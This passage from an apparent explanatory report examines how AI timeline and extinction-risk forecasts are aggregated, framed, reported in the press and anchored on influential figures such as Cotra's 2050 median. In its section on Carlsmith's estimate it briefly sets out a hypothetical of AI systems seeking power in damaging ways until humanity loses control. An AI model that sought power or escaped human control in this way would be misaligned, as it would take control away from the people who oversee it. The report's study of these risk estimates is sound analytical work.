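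### From three answers to one curve

Each participant gave only three points, so the organisers had to fill in the rest. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for how far the curve stretches into the future. Two numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the program chose the curve with the smallest squared errors. If $F_i(t)$ is the chance that person $i$'s curve gives for arrival by year $t$, the group's forecast is the average

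$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50 percent.

The averaged curve may not describe anyone's opinion. Suppose one researcher gives a 90 percent chance of arrival by 2030 and four others give 5 percent. The average is 22 percent, which none of the five believes. The early part of the curve depends heavily on the people with the shortest timelines. In the 2023 survey, the average reached 10 percent in 2027. That could mean most researchers saw a small chance of arrival by 2027 or a few saw a large one.

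A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100 percent, so it can't represent the view that such machines may never exist. When participants in the 2023 survey wrote "never" or "infinity" for one of the probabilities, the organisers entered 100 million years. They reported that the results didn't depend on the size of this number.

Zhang and colleagues combined the answers differently. They took the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's stretch numbers, and drew a single curve from the two. This reduces the influence of extreme answers and gives a steeper curve, which makes the group look more certain about the date. But when they reanalysed the 2016 answers this way, the headline date moved only from 2061 to 2058.

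The choice of participants mattered more. In 2016, researchers who had gone to university in Asia gave an average forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had gone to university in North America. The combined forecast of 45 years therefore depends partly on how many people from each region had published at the two conferences and responded to the survey.

### Four questions about catastrophe

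"Extremely bad" could cover many outcomes less severe than extinction, so in 2022 AI Impacts added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, every participant was due to receive the "extremely bad" question and one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| Event in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
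|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines better at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the question about losing control got the higher median in both 2022 and 2023. The two questions drew only 149 and 162 answers in 2022, and AI Impacts thought the difference could be chance. It also suggested a possible cause, the representativeness heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how well it fits their mental picture. The 2023 groups were much larger, and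 the 3.2-point gap between their means is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

The doubling of the median exaggerates this effect. People prefer round numbers, so many answer 5 or 10 percent, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. On the loss-of-control question, 51.4 percent of the 661 participants answered 10 percent or more. If ten of them had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have dropped below 10 percent.

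Adding a 100-year limit barely changed the answers. Researchers may think nearly all of the danger lies in this century, but a question about all future time should leave room for more risk, especially for people who expect full automation to take about a century. Participants may instead be turning a general level of worry into a number without thinking much about the time horizon.

None of these questions measures the chance of literal extinction. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts reply that it is unclear how participants divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and that some mentioned other disasters in their written comments. She adds that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

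### Five answers, four headlines

Even with one question and one set of answers, the headline number depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose five experts give the chance of extinction as 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent, and the mean is

$$\frac{0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50}{5} \approx 13\%.$$

Some forecasters prefer to average the odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 50 percent is odds of 1 and 10 percent is odds of about 0.11. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

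$$\left(0.0010 \times 0.0101 \times 0.0526 \times 0.1111 \times 1\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.036.$$

Odds of 0.036 are a probability of about 3.5 percent. A journalist could also skip the averaging and report that "40 percent of experts say at least 10 percent". All four summaries are correct, but readers who each saw only one would form quite different impressions.

Extreme answers also affect the rules differently. If the most worried expert answered 99 percent instead of 50, the mean would rise from 13 to 23 percent and the median would stay at 5. If the least worried expert answered one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean and median would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.5 to about 0.9 percent. A single answer of zero would reduce it to zero. A quarter of the 2022 participants gave zero for an extremely bad outcome, so anyone applying this rule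 to their answers would first have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend on which number they chose.

The best rule depends on why the experts differ. If a minister thinks that one of the five is right but has no idea which, the mean is the probability to use. If the experts have separate pieces of evidence, the case for combining their odds is stronger. The median is useful when some answers are probably mistakes or jokes. News reports seldom mention which rule was used. IFLScience described 5 percent as the "mean prediction" of the 2023 survey, but the means for the two questions it was discussing were 16.2 and 14.4 percent.

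### How "half of AI researchers" formed

The most influential summary of the 2022 survey used the share of respondents whose estimates met a threshold, rather than a median or mean. Of the 162 people who answered the question about losing control of AI, 81 gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Tristan Harris applied this result to the whole profession in a talk with Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* reported that he said 50 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI".

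The claim reached the New York Times in March 2023, when Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone. They wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had answered a survey about AI risk, and that half had put the risk at 10 percent or more. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction".

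Some versions were closer to the survey results. In a television interview that *Video Link* transcribes, the presenter attributed the claim to "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey and described the event as "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the 48 percent of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more in the broader question. Other versions were less accurate, such as the one in Manila Bulletin, which left out the survey and referred to AI researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to".

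The shortest versions kept a probability but omitted most of the rest of the forecast. They dropped "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which left only extinction, and usually didn't mention that the question had no time limit. They described 81 people who had answered one question as half of a profession. They also left out the median of 5 percent that the organisers had published on the same page for a similar question.

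In May 2023 Sundin pointed out in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the news site Warp News, that AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people and that 162 is only 4 percent of them. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* likewise complained that only about a fifth of the respondents had answered. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also published a fact-check.

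The figure of 4 percent is a weak objection because AI Impacts never showed the question to most of the 738 participants. It gave each question to a random group to keep the survey short. The response rate that matters is 17 percent, the share of the people invited who took part. A random group of 162 is large enough for a rough estimate. If half of them gave an answer of at least 10 percent, the share among all 738 was probably between about 42 and 58 percent. The result was similar in 2023, when 51.4 percent of 661 people gave an answer of at least 10 percent.

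Sundin's complaint about the choice of question is stronger. Harris and the others used the wording with the highest estimate. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and between 41 and 51 percent did so on the three extinction questions. Only the question about losing control produced a majority. "Between about 40 and 50 percent of the researchers who replied" would have been accurate and still alarming.

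Sundin also objected to the comparison with a plane. Aircraft engineers know their machine and have records of past crashes, but he thought asking researchers about AI that nobody knew how to build was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote this, but an engineer could still base a 10 percent estimate on tests and crash records, while the researchers had only their judgement. AI Impacts had told them that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

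### Who answers, and whether the questions lead them

About 85 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent on the loss-of-control question, the true share at or above 10 percent would be about 8 percent, instead of the 51 percent found among respondents. If all of them would have answered 10 percent or more, it would be about 93 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but however large the sample is, narrowing this range requires evidence about the people who didn't respond.

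Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. This partly supports Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who suspected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that busy senior people would ignore the email and junior ones would answer it. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent in both industry and academia, and citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of dates.

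Critics worry most that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that participants were paid $50, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any questions reached the end. Its best evidence is that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the full sample. Committed worriers are unlikely to say they have thought so little about the subject, so they can't account for the 5 percent. They may have had more influence on the means, because high answers raise a mean more than a median.

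Some people declined to take the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions because many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. AI Impacts estimates that about 15 percent of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and argues that many of them probably leave before they reach the page that mentions extinction. That limits the bias from the absence of people like Dietterich but doesn't rule it out.

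Dietterich also objected that participants had to assume that machines would one day beat people at every task. The "extremely bad" question did require this assumption, but the three extinction questions did not and had higher means, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His objection is harder to answer, because participants who had never considered the subject had to produce a probability within minutes, and a question about extinction suggests that extinction is a serious possibility.

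Critics also objected that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that support work on existential risk. Grace replied that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that to reduce bias the team spent much of the funding on paying participants. She also defended asking for guesses, because people had often claimed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and even unreliable answers can show this to be false. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it supports the claim that many researchers take the risk seriously much better than it supports 5 percent as an estimate of the risk.

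### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found the largest framing effect in this field. In work that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023, FRI asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent among people who answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million among those who read examples of unlikely events and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The first estimate is about 750,000 times the second.

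FRI changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples. People asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100. The examples also gave respondents anchors. One was the chance of being killed by lightning, which FRI gave as 1 in 300,000, and "1 in 20" looks enormous beside it.

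Grace and colleagues cite the finding as a reason for caution about their own survey. In her later reply, Grace gave several reasons to doubt that researchers who wrote "5%" meant a tiny chance. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many participants gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they had meant a tiny chance too. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest, with a median of 9 percent. If the high numbers came from confusion about percentages, further thought should have lowered their estimates.

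These arguments make it unlikely that the researchers' real median was 1 in 15 million. But they don't show that 5 percent is a stable belief, because nobody gave AI Impacts' participants the other format. For members of the public, it seems more likely that many had no probability in mind and came up with one based on how the question was asked. If so, neither figure is what the public thinks.

### The 3 percent who named existential risk

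*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London. In June and July 2024, they asked people who had recently published AI papers an open question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse with 9.9 percent and misinformation with 8.8 percent. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and another 4.0 percent named alignment and control.

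This result is weaker evidence against AI Impacts than it looks, because the open question recorded only each person's greatest worry. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation could reasonably name misinformation. With 51 categories, even a very common worry can end up with a small share. The survey's publicists still presented it as something close to a refutation of AI Impacts. The title of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* continues with the answer "Our survey suggests not", which the survey doesn't support.

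AI Impacts also found widespread worry about misinformation in its 2023 survey. It asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent of participants saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the same survey, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent or more. The two surveys also covered different people, since O'Donovan and colleagues included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

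O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if their expertise let them see the future, and for asking about extinction in a way that excludes other concerns. O'Donovan's open question doesn't suggest an answer, so it is the better guide to what researchers consider most important, but it can't replace a question about probability. Nonresponse is also a greater problem for their survey than for AI Impacts. They sent 99,516 invitations and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the people invited.

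Tech Brew (2025) also reported a more optimistic headline number from the same survey, in which 54 percent of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 percent saw more risks. It noted that they had answered before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying. This result doesn't contradict AI Impacts either. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

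### Scenarios and dates from an expert panel

FRI now runs a panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. In its first report, from November 2025, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked the experts which description would best match reality. It announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. The wording soon led to a dispute.

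One objection was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that they could still choose "slow", because the question asked only for the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This is a fair defence of the question, but it means the 28 percent includes people who expected much less than the slow scenario describes. The label "slow" may also have influenced what panelists considered normal.

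A more serious objection was that FRI had reported predicted vote shares as probabilities. It had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when they looked back from the end of 2030. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60 percent chance of progress so rapid that everyone would vote for "rapid", and that otherwise no one would. The most likely vote share is then 100 percent, but the average over both possibilities is 60 percent. The reported figure is a probability only if panelists gave the average and expected the vote to be unanimous. In December 2025, FRI changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

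FRI's newer dates come with a condition that is easy to lose. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, it gave forecasts for AI that outperforms even very good professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that such AI arrives this century. If a forecaster gives that an 80 percent chance, a date of 2050 means a chance of

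$$0.8 \times 50\% = 40\%$$

by 2050. The forecaster's unconditional median would be later.

The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the one from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which is easy to mistake for confirmation, but the two groups answered different questions. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and assumed only that science would continue without major disruption. FRI left out occupations that are mainly physical and assumed arrival by 2100.

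## How influential medians shaped later AI forecasts, 2020 to 2026

When two AI forecasts give the same year, one forecaster may have taken it from the other. AI forecasters read each other's work, and in 2020 and 2021 they began checking their own estimates against the same few numbers. If those numbers anchored later forecasts, as arbitrary numbers anchor people's estimates in laboratory experiments, then later forecasts close to them are weaker evidence than they seem.

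### The reference numbers

Ajeya Cotra wrote the most influential of these forecasts, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), at Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation and major funder of work on AI risk. The report, usually called "Bio Anchors", estimates when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". Cotra defined this as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20 to 30 percent a year.

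Cotra began by estimating the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew this amount, so she took reference points from biology, ranging from the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime to that of all animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90 percent of her probability across these reference points and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. These reference points are the "anchors" of the title and are unrelated to the psychological anchoring effect.

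She then projected how fast the affordable amount would grow as chips got cheaper, budgets rose and better methods made each calculation go further. If that amount grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{computation required} / \text{computation available})}{\log g}.$$

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by one of the co-authors of *AI 2027*, puts $g$ at 3.6 in Cotra's projections and 10.7 in reality. A trillionfold gap takes about 22 years to close at the lower rate and about 12 at the higher one. (Cotra had growth slow down eventually, so her own date was later than this simple sum gives.)

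Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* also lists her conservative and aggressive medians, 2090 and 2040, and the matching chances of transformative AI by 2036, ranging from 2 to 45 percent. People still remembered the 2050 median, even though Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

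The next reference point was *AI Timelines*, by Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive. It gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky drew on Cotra's report, other foundation reports, and AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which he read as giving a 50 percent chance by about 2060. Another of the foundation reports, which considered little more than how long and how hard people had been trying to build such AI, gave only 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky's estimates were therefore partly a summary of earlier headline numbers. He noted that slightly different survey questions had produced much later dates.

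In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. By "existential catastrophe" he meant extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He warned that his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which gives a range of roughly 3 to 30 percent for AI.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached his number in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. They were that people could build AI capable of strategic planning by 2070 (65 percent), that they would have strong incentives to do so (80), that safe versions would be much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones (40), that some systems would seek power in damaging ways (65), that this would grow until humanity lost control (40), and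 that the result would be an existential catastrophe (95):

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

In 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. Adding ten points to each of the first five probabilities would be enough to do that, since the product would then be 12 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, called the calculation a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He means that a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. In Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles, people made the opposite mistake and overestimated the probability of a chain of likely steps.

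### Four reasons for forecasts to agree

Later forecasts could cluster around these numbers for at least four reasons, and each should leave a different trace.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Small steps away from an old number, even when the forecaster has a new model. People who met different numbers first stay apart. |
| Reasonable deference | Movement toward people who know more, and further movement when those people change their minds. |
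| Shared evidence | Agreement among people who haven't seen each other's numbers. Revisions at the same time, after the same news. |
| Reputation | Public numbers closer to the respectable range than private ones. Revisions smaller than the real change of mind. |

There is also a more formal test for forecasters who update too slowly. If $p_t$ is someone's probability today that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, then their own expectation of tomorrow's probability should be the same:

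$$E[p_{t+1}] = p_t.$$

Someone who expects to become more confident next year should be more confident now. A long run of revisions in the same direction may therefore mean that a forecaster is updating too slowly, but it is weak evidence, because several pieces of news can point the same way by chance. The median date in an AGI forecast also moves later as years pass without AGI, even when the forecaster updates correctly.

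### Two forecasters' histories

The AI Futures Project has published how Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for AGI changed over the years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
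| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough reconstructions from what he said about 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even so, his date moved about 20 years earlier in the same year that Cotra published a median of 2050. In a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, he had called her framework the place where "all discussion of AI timelines should begin". He recalls changing each input in her spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a date near 2030. He kept the structure of Cotra's model but rejected her median, which is close to the opposite of what anchoring predicts.

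Yudkowsky instead asked why forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then choose inputs to match, if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He was recalling a spreadsheet from about five years earlier, so his account doesn't establish whether the intuition or the inputs came first.

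Lifland's forecasting history shows more signs of influence from others. In 2021 his view was "roughly similar" to Karnofsky's summary, and so indirectly to the survey behind it. At the time he discounted short timelines because he thought the AI safety community attracted people who held them. In *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI*, Lifland (2022) listed his contrarian instincts among the probably unjustified reasons for his doubts. His median then moved earlier five times in a row.

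He attributes the change in 2022 to AI's unexpectedly fast progress on two benchmarks, and thinks GPT-4 and perhaps Cotra's revised forecast explain the next change. He no longer remembers why he changed his forecast by three years in mid-2024, but believes it was at least partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". That could mean anchoring, deference or a wish to fit in, or he may have heard good arguments. In 2025 he moved his forecast later twice, after corrections to his group's model and early results from a new one, so his changes weren't all toward his colleagues' views.

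Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026. Lifland changed his more, but Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him. By then Lifland and Kokotajlo were building models together, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent forecasts. Shared evidence can also be one-sided. Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on, and cites this as a reason to be uneasy about risk estimates as high as 80 percent.

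### Cotra changes her mind

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She gave a separate reason for each part of the change. One was that she now counted AI that could automate AI research as transformative, because it could quickly produce AI able to do everything else. Another was that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She seems to have derived the new forecast afresh, but she suspected that other factors influenced it too.

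One bias was what she called "sluggish updating incentives". The more she changed her forecast, the less reasonable her earlier one would look, so she had a motive to change it too little. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short. She admitted to being less curious than she should be about the views of people outside that circle, and said she didn't know what to do with these biases. This is unusually direct evidence that reputation matters, and because the pressures pushed in both directions, it also shows why nobody can simply correct for it. She has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to researchers at METR and Redwood Research, who have more hands-on experience with the latest AI. If so, agreement between her date and theirs is now little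 evidence beyond their own forecast.

Ajeya Cotra's new median immediately became a headline. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) linked to her post, and a reader suggested adding her 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 to the title, in case people thought "we're ok until 2040".

Alexander traces most of the error in the original report to its estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed. Cotra had found research in which the requirement halved every 16 months. She used such results as "anchoring points" but lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because she thought they came from unusually easy problems. Alexander uses an estimate of about eight months for the actual halving time. By that estimate, Cotra's error came from adjusting in the wrong direction, not from staying too close to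 16 months.

The writer Charles Platt joked that experts always predict AI in 30 years' time, and Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reads Cotra's 2020 report as giving a date of 2052. Alexander was at first reassured that this date agreed with expert surveys and the forecasting site Metaculus, but then wondered whether all of them were fudging their numbers toward the same comfortable distance. Many forecasters have since abandoned 30 years, sometimes very quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the author raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 to just under 30 percent, largely because of what new systems could do. The author also calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", and other people's numbers can most easily shift unstable beliefs.

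### Did 2050 govern Open Philanthropy's money?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky objected to much more than Carlsmith's arithmetic. He charged that around 2020 Open Philanthropy had in effect believed in a median timeline of 30 years and a risk of ruin below 10 percent, and that these beliefs controlled its grants. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions based on roughly those premises. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines had been able to direct substantial money, and examples of dissenters inside the foundation would not change his mind.

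In the discussion under the post, a researcher who had worked at an institute funded by the foundation agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about 10 percent fairly summarized the foundation's beliefs. But the researcher thought these beliefs had made little difference to technical grants, because funders usually plan for early arrival and high risk anyway, where they can do the most good. The researcher also remembered someone from the foundation refusing to reveal a belief for fear that grantees would tailor their work to it.

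Karnofsky replied that a 10 to 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036 had felt like "plenty to motivate urgent action". He said he had spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50 percent. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad predictions, but denied that bad predictions must have led to bad decisions.

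Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought that when a funder says AI is probably far off but pays for some papers just in case, the resulting papers do more harm than good. He also thought that researchers know what their funders want to hear.

The two sides largely agree on the number but disagree about whether a funder acts on its median or on the early part of its distribution. Karnofsky's account is plausible because a foundation that planned only for 2050 would have had little reason to treat AI risk as urgent in 2016. But almost all the evidence is testimony from people with a stake in the dispute, and nobody produced a grant-by-grant record. The median may have had more influence outside the foundation. Even the researcher who defended the foundation said that some communities deferred heavily to its views, though more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money.

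Some of the disagreement also depends on which event is being forecast. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition requires the whole world economy to more than double in four years, and said his own median for that was still around 2045. The arrival of AGI is a different event, so it can't be used to score her 2050 forecast.

### Forecasters who could not see each other's numbers

The best way to tell whether forecasts agree because of shared evidence or anchoring is to collect them before people see anyone else's. In 2017, Ord asked staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to each draw a curve of the probability of AGI over time without seeing the others' curves. The medians, which Ord reported in a reply to Yudkowsky, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

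Five of the eight forecasts fall within four years of each other, so forecasts can cluster tightly even when nobody copies. But the forecasters were colleagues, and earlier conversations could have influenced them even though the exercise hid their curves from each other. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembers 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when some leading researchers were arguing for timelines of five years. The exercise also shows that there was no consensus on 2050 for Cotra to adopt, at least in Oxford.

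FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was a much larger test. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI paid for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning, so participants had good reason to try to change each other's minds.

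| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters, median | AI experts, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

After months of argument, the two groups had barely converged. If seeing another number were enough to move people toward it, the eightfold gap on extinction should have shrunk considerably. FRI later brought together a smaller group of sceptics and worried forecasters to look for the source of their disagreement. The sceptics finished with a median of 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried forecasters with 20 percent. Much of the gap came from different views of how the world works in general.

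The tournament result counts against the idea that forecasters keep moving toward whatever figure they saw last. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the first number a person hears, because every participant had already committed to an estimate. The experiment on job replacement suggests that people who have done so move very little. The experts may also have absorbed Ord's 1 in 10 or Carlsmith's 5 percent long before the tournament.

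Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters had sensed which answers their funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted. A commenter replied that they had disagreed with the foundation far too much for that. Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, had predicted training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky conceded that they might have been honestly wrong. The superforecasters were independent but still badly underestimated AI spending, and the same group produced the low figure for extinction.

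### Protecting independent estimates

Copying is costly because it reduces how much a group knows. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is worth only as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Adding another thousand forecasters would hardly change it.

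The simplest protection is to have people record their own estimates before they see anyone else's. In 2020, Zhi Da and Xing Huang published a test of this on Estimize, a website where people predict company earnings. Users who could see other people's forecasts made better individual predictions, but the group's average got worse because they left out information that only they had. The site began to hide other forecasts until users had entered their own. The earlier experiment with an algorithm's recommendations may have found so little benefit from guessing first because it scored individual decisions, while the gain is mostly in the average. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found something similar in 2011 among 144 students in Zurich. When students saw each other's answers to factual questions, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

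Discussion can still help if it comes after experts have made their own estimates. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure Cotra described, because nobody can tell who changed their mind. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons and worse in two, and better than ordinary meetings in five of eight. Many of these studies used students and questions with known answers, conditions very different from forecasting AGI.

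Each round shows everyone the group's median, which can itself become an anchor. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received each other's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. An AI panel could collect private distributions, circulate the arguments without the numbers, and then ask for forecasts again. Members would still remember earlier forecasts such as 2050 or 1 in 10, so the panel would also have to ask which forecasts they had already read.

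## Extinction percentages from AI pioneers and company leaders, 2023 to mid-2026

None of the best-known individual estimates of AI risk came from a procedure like that. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, gave theirs in interviews and talks, as did Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, and Dario Amodei. They were often simply answering someone who had asked for a number.

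| Speaker | Figure | Event | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | about 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | none | several estimates combined |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10 to 25% | catastrophe, including through misuse | none | none given |
| Musk, 2024 | 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity | none | agreement with Hinton |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10 to 20% | "existential threat" | none | own estimate above 50%, lowered for others' views |
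| Hinton, 2025 | 10 to 20% | AI takes over | none | "wild guess" |
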